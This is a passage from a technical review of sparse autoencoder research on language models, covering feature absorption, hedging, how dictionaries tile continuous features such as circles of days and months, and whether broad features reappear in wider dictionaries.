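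Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for the nested case in trained SAEs. They began with artificial data containing four features with perpendicular directions, one present on 25% of inputs and the others each on 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned one latent for each feature. They then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one. The common feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

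This experiment suggests that absorption is a sign of nesting when the number of latents matches the number of features, but nobody knows how many features a real model has. Absorption also doesn't require strict nesting. When the rarer feature occurred without the common one 5% of the time, the SAE still showed partial absorption. The common feature's latent fired at only two thirds of its usual strength on inputs that contained both features.

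To study a real model, Chanin and colleagues chose spelling because it gave them a hierarchy whose correct answers they could check. In this hierarchy, "short" is a child of "words starting with S". They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations that best indicates whether a word starts with that letter. They then compared the probes with the latents of SAEs with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs for the model.

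One SAE for layer 3 has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the accuracy of its firings with the share of S-words it fires on, is 0.81 out of 1. Yet it doesn't fire on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

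Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this contribution by removing each latent in turn and measuring how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they took the S component out of that latent's direction and repeated the test, so the model was relying on the general S component inside the specific latent.

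The activation vector for "short" contains a component that also appears for other S-words, and the model uses it to answer. We would expect this of a model with a hierarchy, at least on this task, but the dictionary did not show it. The objective can thus be responsible for the splitting even when the model has a real parent feature. But because the objective can cause splitting, we cannot infer a parent feature from splitting alone, without something like the probe.

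The researchers then counted such cases. They recorded an absorption when the probe correctly identified the letter, all of the letter's main latents were inactive, and another latent, slightly aligned with the probe, clearly had the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is these cases as a share of the words the probe classified correctly. The rate rose with width and with sparsity, and Shi and colleagues put the highest mean rates at about 35%. It showed no clear pattern across layers. Absorption also occurred in smaller sets of SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs.

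Both trends fit the view that the training objective produces the splitting. A wider dictionary has more latents for single words, each of which can take over the parent's component, and a stricter limit on activity penalizes a second active latent more heavily. Ordinary splitting, such as one SAE's separate latents for words starting with "L" and "l", also became more common with greater sparsity. The number of apparent children therefore depends partly on the sparsity that experimenters choose, which is not a property of the model.

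The absorption rates are rough estimates. Chanin and colleagues regard them as underestimates, because the rule ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's component. But Shi and colleagues point out that the researchers set the thresholds by hand and did not estimate how often the rule reports absorption where there is none. The rule also stops working at about layer 18, where the model has already moved the letter's identity to a later token. First letters are also an unusual kind of parent, since nearly every word in the vocabulary has one.

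Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the L1 penalty on nested features without affecting the reconstruction. They overstate the reduction because they let the combined direction be longer than one, which gives an input with both features a penalty of 1 instead of √2. With directions of length one, the penalty on such an input is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), where δ is the share of the parent's strength that the child's latent has taken over. This still falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1, so the conclusion holds. Shi and colleagues note that the proof compares only one family of solutions, so it does not show that the best dictionary absorbs. Dorrell's condition partly fills this gap, since it excludes every optimum in which one latent fires only when another does.

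### The broad latent may be an artefact too

The broad latent in the narrow dictionary, which the argument so far has left unexamined, may also be a product of the training objective. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, it blends correlated features into the latents it has. They call this hedging. The reconstruction term in the loss causes it, whereas the sparsity term causes absorption.

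Their simplest example is an SAE with a single latent and data with two perpendicular features. The parent is present on 25% of inputs, and the child on a fifth of those. Ideally, the latent would point along the parent's direction, but the learned latent also had a child component about a quarter as large as its parent component. Some inputs with the parent also contain the child, so a blend of the two directions gives a smaller average squared error than the parent direction alone. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help, because the child component never makes the latent fire on additional inputs.

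Dorrell reaches the same conclusion from the optimality conditions. An optimal dictionary with a latent for dogs but none for labradors must mix part of the labrador direction into the dog latent, even if the model's dog and labrador directions are perpendicular.

Hedging can occur without nesting. When the second feature was only twice as likely to occur with the first as without it, the latent still blended the two under a weak L1 penalty, but not under a strong one. When the second feature was less likely to occur with the first, the latent acquired a negative component of the second. A broad latent in a narrow dictionary could therefore be an average of features that tend to occur together, without representing a general concept. If a wider dictionary then separated those features, the result would look like a parent splitting into its children.

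Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training it, and trained an unenlarged copy on the same data for comparison. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones represent, the old latents' directions should shift as those parts moved out. Absorption would not cause this shift, because it leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged. At every width, the shift along the new latents' directions exceeded what random directions would produce, and it was far larger at widths of 4,096 and below.

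In a separate case study, they added one latent, which learned to fire on style sheet links in web page code. The existing latent that lost the largest part of its direction was one for "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. The two look like a real parent and child, since "rel" has other uses, but the parent's direction included part of the child until the child got its own latent.

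These results are directly relevant to the forest that Luo and colleagues extracted from the neighbouring layer of the same model. The forest's two narrowest dictionaries have 2,048 and 4,096 latents, and ordinary SAEs hedge heavily at those widths. Many of the parents near the top of the forest may therefore be blends, although Luo and colleagues trained their dictionaries differently enough that the amount of hedging could also differ.

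Adjusting the width cannot remove both problems, because absorption is worse in wide dictionaries and hedging is worse in narrow ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, have less absorption. But these inner groups are in effect narrow dictionaries, so they have more hedging. With artificial data, Chanin and colleagues found that the two errors nearly cancelled when they gave the inner group a quarter of the usual weight in the loss. They also show that a single weight cannot always balance the errors for every feature.

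A blended latent is an artefact only if the model itself keeps the features apart. Shi and colleagues point out that models merge correlated features in some settings, and a dictionary that reproduces such a merger describes the model correctly. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence about the model's own representation.

### Changing the objective while keeping the model

If the dictionary's training objective causes splitting, changing that objective should change how much splitting occurs, even with the same model. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *C2R*. They argue that splitting and absorption both arise because the usual sparsity terms score each input separately. Nothing in the loss requires a concept to activate the same latent on different inputs, so it can activate different latents in different contexts.

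The proposed remedy is an additional penalty, computed over a whole batch of inputs. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of the latent's squared strengths across the batch. It adds this to the same quantity for the latent with the most similar direction, and gives more weight to pairs whose directions are more alike. In the nested example, a batch of 1,000 inputs has 90 with the parent alone and 10 with both features. The L1 penalty is 110 with separate latents and 104 with a combined one, so it favours absorption. The new quantity, before weighting, is about 13.2 with separate latents and 14.0 with a combined one, so it favours separate latents. The weighting strengthens this effect, because the separate latents are perpendicular and their new penalty is therefore zero.

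Jin and colleagues tested the penalty on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents and an average of 60 to 120 active per input. Adding the penalty reduced both splitting and absorption, and the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour as well as they did without it. Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both but reconstructed less accurately. The theoretical guarantee against absorption depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs that the researchers checked.

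This is the most direct evidence that the objective affects splitting, since the activations were the same in both conditions. It also means that the activations alone do not determine how much a dictionary splits, because dictionaries with more and less splitting describe them about equally well. But the experiment does not show that the objective is the whole cause. Some splitting remained, and the researchers acknowledge that a penalty on latents with similar directions could also suppress distinct features that happen to be similar. As in the work on absorption, they start by assuming that the features of language models are hierarchical and that SAEs distort them.

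### How far the proofs reach

The mathematical case is strongest for dictionaries that minimise a loss with an L1 penalty. Dorrell's conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. They also allow any activation strengths, whereas an SAE has to compute them with a simple encoder, and they do not establish how closely trained SAEs approach such optima.

They apply less to TopK SAEs, which have no L1 term. In a TopK SAE, weaker activations don't in themselves reduce the loss, and a combined latent helps only by freeing one of the k places for another latent. Jin and colleagues' proof covers this case, but it shows only that a fully absorbed pair takes one place where separate latents take two. At every intermediate stage, both latents still fire and take two places. The gradual adjustment that makes nested latents unstable under L1 therefore frees no places under TopK.

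Absorption can nevertheless occur in SAEs of this kind. Chanin and colleagues generated data with twelve features, one of them nested in another, and trained an SAE that allows an average of two active latents per input. The data contain an average of 2.14 features per input, slightly more than the SAE can represent separately. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, and the SAE learned to do it. If the SAE allowed more active latents, this particular incentive would disappear. But real SAEs may often have too few active latents per input. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded in 2026 that many commonly used dictionaries do.

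## The view that splitting cuts up continuous features

Some features may have no natural parts. A model could represent temperature, age or the time of year as a position on a curve, and an SAE has only a finite number of latents to describe it. A small dictionary would cover the curve with a few broad latents, and a larger one would use many narrow latents. Splitting would then reflect a real continuous structure in the model, such as a circle, a curve or a subspace, but the boundaries between the narrow latents would be arbitrary.

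Cutting up a continuous feature can produce what looks like a hierarchy. Suppose a model arranges the months on a circle. A latent that covers a quarter of the circle might fire on December, January and February, and a researcher would probably label it "winter". In a wider dictionary, latents for single months would look like its children. But a broad latent for January, February and March would describe the circle equally well, and a clustering algorithm would return a tree in either case.

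### Days and months on circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for features of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped an SAE's latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In both models, the days of the week appeared in order around a circle in the plot for one group, and the months did the same in the plot for another.

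They count a group as a genuine multi-dimensional feature only if no rotation separates it into simpler features that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or never occur together, as dog breeds might. A circle can't be separated in either way, because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position.

Mistral 7B also uses its circles to calculate. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. Engels and colleagues moved the model's position on the circle to that of another day or month and set the rest of the activation vector to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 failed nearly all of these questions despite having the circles, so a circle's presence alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

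### How an SAE tiles a circle

A latent has only one direction, so a single latent can't represent every point on a circle, but four can if there is one for each end of two perpendicular axes. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs of increasing width, with an L1 penalty, on points of a circle. With 8 latents and then 24, the directions spread out around the circle and each latent fired on a shorter arc. The loss kept falling slightly and levelled off only after dozens of latents.

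This tiling lowers the loss for the same reason that a combined "blue square" latent does. Suppose the circle has radius 1, the latents are evenly spaced, and the two nearest latents rebuild each point exactly. Their strengths then add up to 1.27 on average with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. Blue and square have only one combination, but a circle has endless directions between its axes, so each further latent lowers the average sum, though by less each time because the sum can't fall below 1.

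The tiles would also pass the usual tests for parent and child latents. In this example, each of the 4 broad latents fires on half of the circle, and each of the 24 narrow latents fires on a twelfth. Every narrow arc lies entirely inside at least one broad arc, so activation coverage is 100%. Each narrow latent's direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.71 with that of the nearest broad latent.

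### How many latents a continuous feature needs

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on the number of latents. Let d be the dimension of the subspace that contains the feature, which is 2 for a circle. Let t be the length of the feature's vectors, ε the largest error allowed on any of them, and k the number of latents that may be active for this feature at once. If k is smaller than d and ε is small enough, the number of latents N must satisfy

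N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the error. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the bound. For instance, a latent can rebuild a point with an error of at most 10% of its length if their directions differ by less than about 5.7 degrees. Covering the circle at that accuracy takes 32 latents, and an error of 5% takes 63. In three dimensions with one active latent, the exponent is 2, and halving the error quadruples the bound. Allowing a second active latent reduces the exponent to 1/2, and halving the error then raises the bound by only about 41%.

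The proof compares areas. The points that a given set of k latents can rebuild within the allowed error ε form a thin band on a sphere of radius t, and the band's share of the sphere's area scales as (ε/t)^(d−k). N latents give at most roughly N^k such sets. Together, their bands must cover every value of the feature, so N^k must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(d−k).

Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to real models. First, the feature must take every value in some patch of the sphere. Seven isolated points on a circle don't fill a patch, and seven latents can reconstruct them exactly. Second, k must be smaller than d. When k reaches d, d perpendicular directions are enough, which takes 2d latents because latent strengths can't be negative. An SAE's sparsity limit applies to all features together, so k isn't fixed for any particular feature.

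Dalili and Mahdavi tested the effect of a tight limit on active latents, using artificial data with features of up to 16 dimensions, four of them present at a time. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents used about 32 latents for each 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension. With 32 active latents, it used 647 for each and explained only 47% of the variance within these features, down from 93%. Four-dimensional features took about 8 latents under both limits. Heavy fragmentation therefore appeared only when the SAE had too few active latents to form a basis for the features present.

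The L1 penalty separately favors splitting, even when a basis is available and any number of latents can be active. By Dorrell's test, adding a latent along the diagonal between two perpendicular latents can lower the loss, just as it can for two independent features that occur together. In d dimensions, the error along the diagonal is λ√d/2, so the incentive to split grows with the dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that any extra direction in the subspace lowers the average loss, because it helps on some inputs and can be inactive on the rest. Their proof assumes ideal activation strengths and a penalty that is not too large, and it doesn't cover TopK.

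The training objective thus partly causes tiling too, so the two views are compatible. They differ on whether the fragments come from a single feature in the model. If the training objective fully explains the splitting, the fragments may have nothing in common except that their parts often occur together. But if the model has a continuous feature, the fragments are pieces of it, and a different kind of dictionary should be able to recover it whole.

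### Recovering the months as one object

Dalili and Mahdavi built such a dictionary, the subspace-aware SAE (SASA). It replaces single latents with groups of several directions and activates only the few groups that respond most strongly to an input. The limit is on the number of active groups, so using all the directions in a group counts no more toward it than using one.

They compared SASA with the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained on layer 8 of Mistral 7B. From each dictionary, they selected the units that fire on at least 20% of the occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens, which gave 77 latents for the SAE and 8 groups for SASA. In the SAE, twelve latents dominated at different points around the circle of months, but together they supplied only 28% of the total activation of the 77. In SASA, two groups dominated and supplied 67% of the total activation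 of the 8. Within the stronger group, the average positions of the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order.

The difference between 77 and 8 is smaller than it looks, because the eight groups contain 64 directions, eight each, and the SAE had twice as many directions overall as SASA. The ring is better evidence, because nothing in SASA's training refers to the order of the months. But the ring is made of twelve average positions, which can't show whether the model uses the space between them.

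Keeping a feature together can reduce accuracy. Dalili and Mahdavi measured how well GPT-2 predicts text when a dictionary's reconstruction replaces its activations, on a scale from 0% (as badly as with the activations set to zero) to 100% (as well as with the original activations). SASA scored 98.7%, while three kinds of ordinary SAE of the same size scored 99.6% or 99.7%. SASA's loss is small, but it is three to four times as large as the SAEs' loss. On Mistral 7B, SASA scored higher than the SAE (95.1% versus 94.1%), although the training of those two dictionaries was less closely matched.

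Dictionaries made of blocks of directions provide similar evidence. In vision models, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found that these dictionaries describe activations more compactly than ordinary SAEs do, with concepts that typically have two to four dimensions. However, *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found that blocks also split continuous features, though less often than SAEs do, and that the splitting persisted with 128, 256 and 512 blocks. When two blocks split a feature, they represented perpendicular components of it instead of separate regions, so fragments of a continuous feature need not be neighbouring patches.

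### Could tiling use up the dictionary?

If tiling keeps lowering the loss, a wide SAE might use its latents on a few common features and miss many rare ones. Michaud and colleagues modelled this concern with an SAE that divides N latents among features to minimise the total loss. The i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^(−β). A large α makes rare features very rare, and a small β means that the loss on a feature falls slowly as it gets more latents.

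If α is smaller than β, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its width N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so discovered features become a smaller share of the latents as the SAE gets wider. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only five times as many features.

A single continuous feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. In one simulation, the most common feature followed the power law, and every other feature needed just one latent. With α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to tiling the common one. The simulation calculated the best allocation under an assumed loss curve, without training an SAE, so its relevance depends on whether real features have such curves.

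In experiments with trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where all points have the same length, the loss could keep falling as the SAE grew to at least 10,000 latents. But when the points' lengths varied between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs didn't tile, and the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling, because real features seem to vary in length. Engels and colleagues had found that the main direction of variation in each of their circles was intensity, so the overall shape is more like a cone.

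The likely reason is the encoder. A ReLU latent fires when an activation vector's score exceeds a threshold, and longer vectors have higher scores. A threshold that limits a latent to 15 degrees on either side of its direction at length 1 lets it fire up to 61 degrees away at length 2, and never at length 0.5. No threshold gives a narrow tile at every length. A TopK SAE might avoid this problem, since it keeps only the highest-scoring latents, and their order need not change when the vector gets longer. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, both of which use thresholds.

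Dense tiling should produce many latents with nearly identical directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose similarity to their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. On an evenly tiled circle, a similarity of 0.97 corresponds to about 25 latents, so this check would miss a circle tiled by 8 or 12. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste much of their width on tiling, because nobody knows how common real features are or what shapes they have.

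### Tests on language models

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied how SAEs represent concepts that plausibly vary continuously, such as colour, temperature, age and year, in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. At layer 19, the activations for these concepts form smooth shapes. Moving an activation vector along a shape changed the model's predictions gradually, for example from words for cold to words for warm.

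They distinguish three outcomes. An SAE captures a feature manifold if a small, fixed set of latents spans it and handles every value. It shatters the manifold if separate latents cover separate regions. In the third outcome, which they call dilution, many overlapping latents represent the manifold, and no small subset of them suffices. To tell these apart, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Across five types of SAE, the reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions each manifold occupies, which indicates dilution.

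Like the rate of absorption, the way a dictionary divides a continuous feature depends partly on the experimenter's choices, including the sparsity setting. In artificial data with known manifolds, TopK SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents per input. Fewer led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

If the cuts are arbitrary but the manifold is real, different SAEs should learn different latents but recover the same shape. Bhalla and colleagues found this pattern. Latents generally matched poorly across SAEs, but the positions they jointly encoded on a given manifold were highly consistent. Arbitrary cuts would also explain why separately trained dictionaries sometimes split the same material differently, as Bricken and colleagues reported.

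The latents for years fit this view less neatly. Most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. A last-digit latent covers many separate points on the curve, so it isn't a tile in the simple sense. A combination of decade and digit looks more like Leask and colleagues' flat set of colours and shapes.

Bhalla and colleagues also took the three most important latents for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature) and tried to sort them by concept. They succeeded using statistics on which latents fire together, but not using cosine similarity between the latents' directions. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that latents for one continuous feature need not point in similar directions. Searches based on cosine similarity, including the one that found the circles, could therefore miss other continuous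 features.

Bhalla and colleagues compared types of SAE but didn't follow individual latents as a dictionary grew. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question of dictionary width. It studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line length, which requires tracking the number of characters so far. The model represents this count on a curve in a six-dimensional subspace. Ten latents cover the curve in overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters, with about two active at a time. When the researchers replaced the activation vector's position in this subspace with the average for another count, the model changed its decision about the line break.

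This is probably the clearest case of a continuous feature that a model uses and a dictionary divides among several latents. But similar latents appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, and when wider dictionaries did split them, they split them by a second variable, the document's line width. This doesn't fit the simple prediction that a wider dictionary cuts the same curve into ever shorter pieces.

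### Empty arcs and discrete categories

Even the circle of weekdays may not be continuous. Engels and colleagues noticed that days and months cluster at the corners of a regular polygon, with nothing between neighbours. But they also found that adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day slightly towards the previous or next one, so the arcs between days might represent time of day.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. It reproduced the small shifts, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. Stating the hour moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large movement in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two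 hours.

They also moved the activation around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer. The output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. In excerpts from ordinary web text, the activations formed seven separate clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that the preceding words cause for all seven days alike. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

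If Gupta and colleagues are right, the covering bound doesn't apply to weekdays, and seven latents for the seven days would match real divisions in the model. A hierarchy with "day of the week" above the seven days would also be consistent with this, since siblings can have a circular order. The result may not generalise, because weekdays are already discrete. Gupta and colleagues didn't test concepts such as colour, and they caution that a weak response to small changes may not be a reliable sign of a discrete state.

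Many of the best-known splits have no plausible continuum behind them. *Tree SAE* describes a dictionary that learns separate latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. There is no series of intermediate marks between a comma and a question mark. The same is true of letters and digits in base64, or of "short" and the other words that start with S. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, a set of mutually exclusive categories such as dog breeds doesn't count as a genuine multi-dimensional feature.

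It is also unclear how common continuous features are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 and found few interpretable ones besides days, months and years. They couldn't tell whether such features are rare or whether their method missed them.

A subspace may still contain a hierarchy. One SASA group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, and each category occupies its own region of the group's six dimensions. This could be a general concept of time with four special cases, as Luo and colleagues would describe it. Bhalla and colleagues list geography among their manifolds and describe its shape as a hierarchical tree.

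## The view that broad features return in larger dictionaries

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) predicts that a broad latent that disappears when it splits will reappear alongside its narrower children once the dictionary is large enough. In this theory, a language model has a fixed set of features, and wider dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If the prediction is right, a sufficiently large dictionary would show the model's hierarchy directly, if the model has one.

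### A fixed set of features

The theory assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly for every activation vector x:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Each direction aᵢ has length one, and each strength zᵢ is zero or positive. There are M features, and at most K of them are present on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that two such sums are close only when their strengths are close. Peng and colleagues call these features atomic. Nobody knows M or K for a real model.

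They prove that this description is nearly unique if features occur in every combination of K and their strengths vary freely within each combination. No other dictionary that meets the same conditions, however wide, can describe every activation vector exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active latents on some inputs.

Leask and colleagues imagined coloured shapes for which combined latents such as "blue square" halved the number of active latents. Their example seems to conflict with this only because every blue square in it has the same vector, which a single direction can reproduce. If a model sometimes represented a strong "blue" with a weak "square" and sometimes the reverse, blue squares would have vectors in many directions. No finite number of combined latents could reproduce every one of them with a single active latent.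 Much of the theory depends on the assumption that strengths vary separately in this way.

### Common features come first

Real dictionaries probably have far fewer than M latents, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The main theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of feature i, meaning the share of inputs on which it is present. Let T(m) be the total prevalence of all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents recovers feature i if

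pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the feature and fires on nearly the same inputs. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so rarer features meet the condition. Those that already met it still do, and they should have a matching latent in every wider dictionary.

The proof starts with a dictionary that keeps only the m most common features, whose average error is at most K × T(m). The theorem assumes that the trained dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, so it can't be much larger than K × T(m). But a dictionary that misrepresents feature i makes an error whenever the feature occurs, which adds an amount proportional to pᵢ to its average error. If pᵢ is large enough compared with T(m), that amount alone would exceed the total error allowed.

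The theorem also requires the dictionary to have the right number of active latents, K. For any two features, each must sometimes occur without the other, since nobody could separate two features that always occur together.

How many features the theorem guarantees will be recovered depends on how quickly prevalence falls. If the i-th most common feature has prevalence proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the guaranteed number grows at least as fast as m^(1−1/α), where m is the dictionary's width. With α = 2, making the dictionary 100 times as wide guarantees about 10 times as many features. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) measured how often latents fire in three TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and found exponents between 1.0 and 1.2. With an exponent of 1.2, the same increase in width guarantees only about twice as many features,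 and with an exponent near 1, the guaranteed number hardly grows.

Latent frequencies only roughly indicate feature frequencies, and the rarest latents fired less often than the power law predicts, which would help recovery. In simulations, Peng and colleagues also recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees. Still, the theorem provides little information about real dictionaries of practical width, so the case for the theory depends mainly on experiments.

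### How a parent disappears and comes back

Nested features violate one of the assumptions, because a child never occurs without its parent. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate version for families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child occurs whenever the parent does. A dictionary recovers all three features if the parent's prevalence is large enough compared with the total prevalence of the families that don't fit in the dictionary.

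This version guarantees only that the latents fire on the right inputs. It can't guarantee their directions, because the parent p and the child c satisfy

z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c)a_p + z_c(a_c − λa_p)

for any number λ. If λ is positive, both sides use two latents that fire on the same inputs, so neither the reconstruction error nor L0 favours one side over the other. A λ of −1 gives absorption. The child's latent then includes the parent's direction, and the parent's strength drops to z_p − z_c, which is zero whenever the two strengths are equal. But if the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, this would require a negative strength, which an SAE does not allow. The theorem excludes absorption by assuming that strengths vary in this way.

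The theorem does not describe what happens to a family before the dictionary recovers it. Peng and colleagues offer an informal model of this stage with three features, "pet", "cat" and "dog". Every pet is either a cat or a dog, and every feature has strength 1 when present. The table shows what a dictionary would learn with one, two or three latents for the family.

| Latents for the family | What they represent | Active per input | Does one fire on every pet? |
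|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Pet" mixed with some "cat" and some "dog" | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | "Pet" plus "cat"; "pet" plus "dog" | 1 | No |
| 3 | "Pet"; "cat"; "dog" | 2 | Yes |

The single latent resembles the blends that Chanin and colleagues found in narrow dictionaries. It responds identically to cats and dogs, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 on each input. Two latents reconstruct both animals exactly, but neither fires on all pets, so the parent feature seems to have split. With three latents, the parent returns as a latent that fires on all pets.

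With strengths fixed at 1, though, the third latent has no advantage, because two latents already reconstruct everything with only one active per input. The third becomes useful when strengths vary. If "pet" has strength 1 and "cat" only 0.5, a latent for "pet" plus "cat" leaves a squared error of 0.125, while separate latents leave none. So for the parent to return, the dictionary must be wide, strengths must vary, and enough latents must be active.

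### Do latents persist as dictionaries grow?

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, doubling the width each time from 512 to 131,072. They then matched latents one to one between dictionaries, counting two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents had a match in all five wider dictionaries.

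A similarity threshold of 0.7 is lenient because a broad latent could count as persistent when the wider dictionary contains only one of its fragments. The labrador latent in the earlier example had a similarity of 0.71 with the general dog direction. Comparing activations is a better safeguard because, if activation strengths were constant, a fragment would have to fire on about half of the broad latent's inputs to reach a correlation of 0.7 with it. By this measure, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted, so fragments probably don't explain most of the matches.

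Chance also affects which latents a dictionary learns. To estimate how much, Peng and colleagues retrained three of the Gemini dictionaries from a different random start.

| Width | Latents matched in a dictionary of the same width from another start | Latents matched in every wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At width 32,768, about half of the latents have no match in the wider dictionary, but almost as many have no match when only the random start changes. The missing matches are therefore weak evidence that widening the dictionary split those latents. At width 512, nearly all latents have a match when only the random start changes, but only 59.2% have one in the wider dictionary, so widening clearly changes the dictionary.

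The theory also predicts that more prevalent latents are more likely to persist. At widths of 16,384 and above, a randomly chosen persistent latent is more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80–92% of cases. Training on different data gave a similar result, with 26–59% of latents matching across pairs of dictionaries trained on five different collections of text. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, at most 15% matched.

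This is good evidence that some latents reflect something stable in the embeddings, and it counts against the idea that wider dictionaries only fragment the latents in narrower ones. But a flat set of features would persist just as well as a hierarchical one. Peng and colleagues needed known hierarchies to test whether broad features return.

### The return of "starts with a"

They used three hierarchies. In the first, the first letter of a word is the parent of its first two letters. In the second, continents are the parents of countries, and the texts are questions about cities. The third is the biological classification of species, with six levels from kingdom to genus. For each category, they chose the latent and firing threshold that best identified its members in half of the data, then measured the F1 score on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score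 was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072.

Scores for both broad and narrow categories rose with dictionary width. If splitting had just continued, the scores for broad categories should have fallen. A wider dictionary offers more latents to choose from, which may account for some of the improvement. No latent at any width could reliably identify a city's continent until the researchers included the question "what continent is [city] in", so the parent concept was not always present when a city was.

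The latent for words starting with "a" in the Gemini model is the clearest case of a parent that disappears and returns. The table shows how often the best latent for "a" fires on words with three different beginnings.

| Width | Words starting with "ab" | Words starting with "ap" | Words starting with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

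At width 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire on most of these words in place of the latent for "a", and the direction of each contains part of the direction for "a". At width 131,072, the three openings again have separate latents, which fire on 75–80% of their words, but the latent for "a" now fires on nearly all of those words too.

The return of broad features is better evidence of a hierarchy in the activations than splitting is. A combined latent, such as one for "blue square", already supplies the "blue" component, so a separate "blue" latent need not be active. Yet in the widest Gemini dictionary, the general latent stays active alongside the specific ones, as one would expect if the model represents the parent separately.

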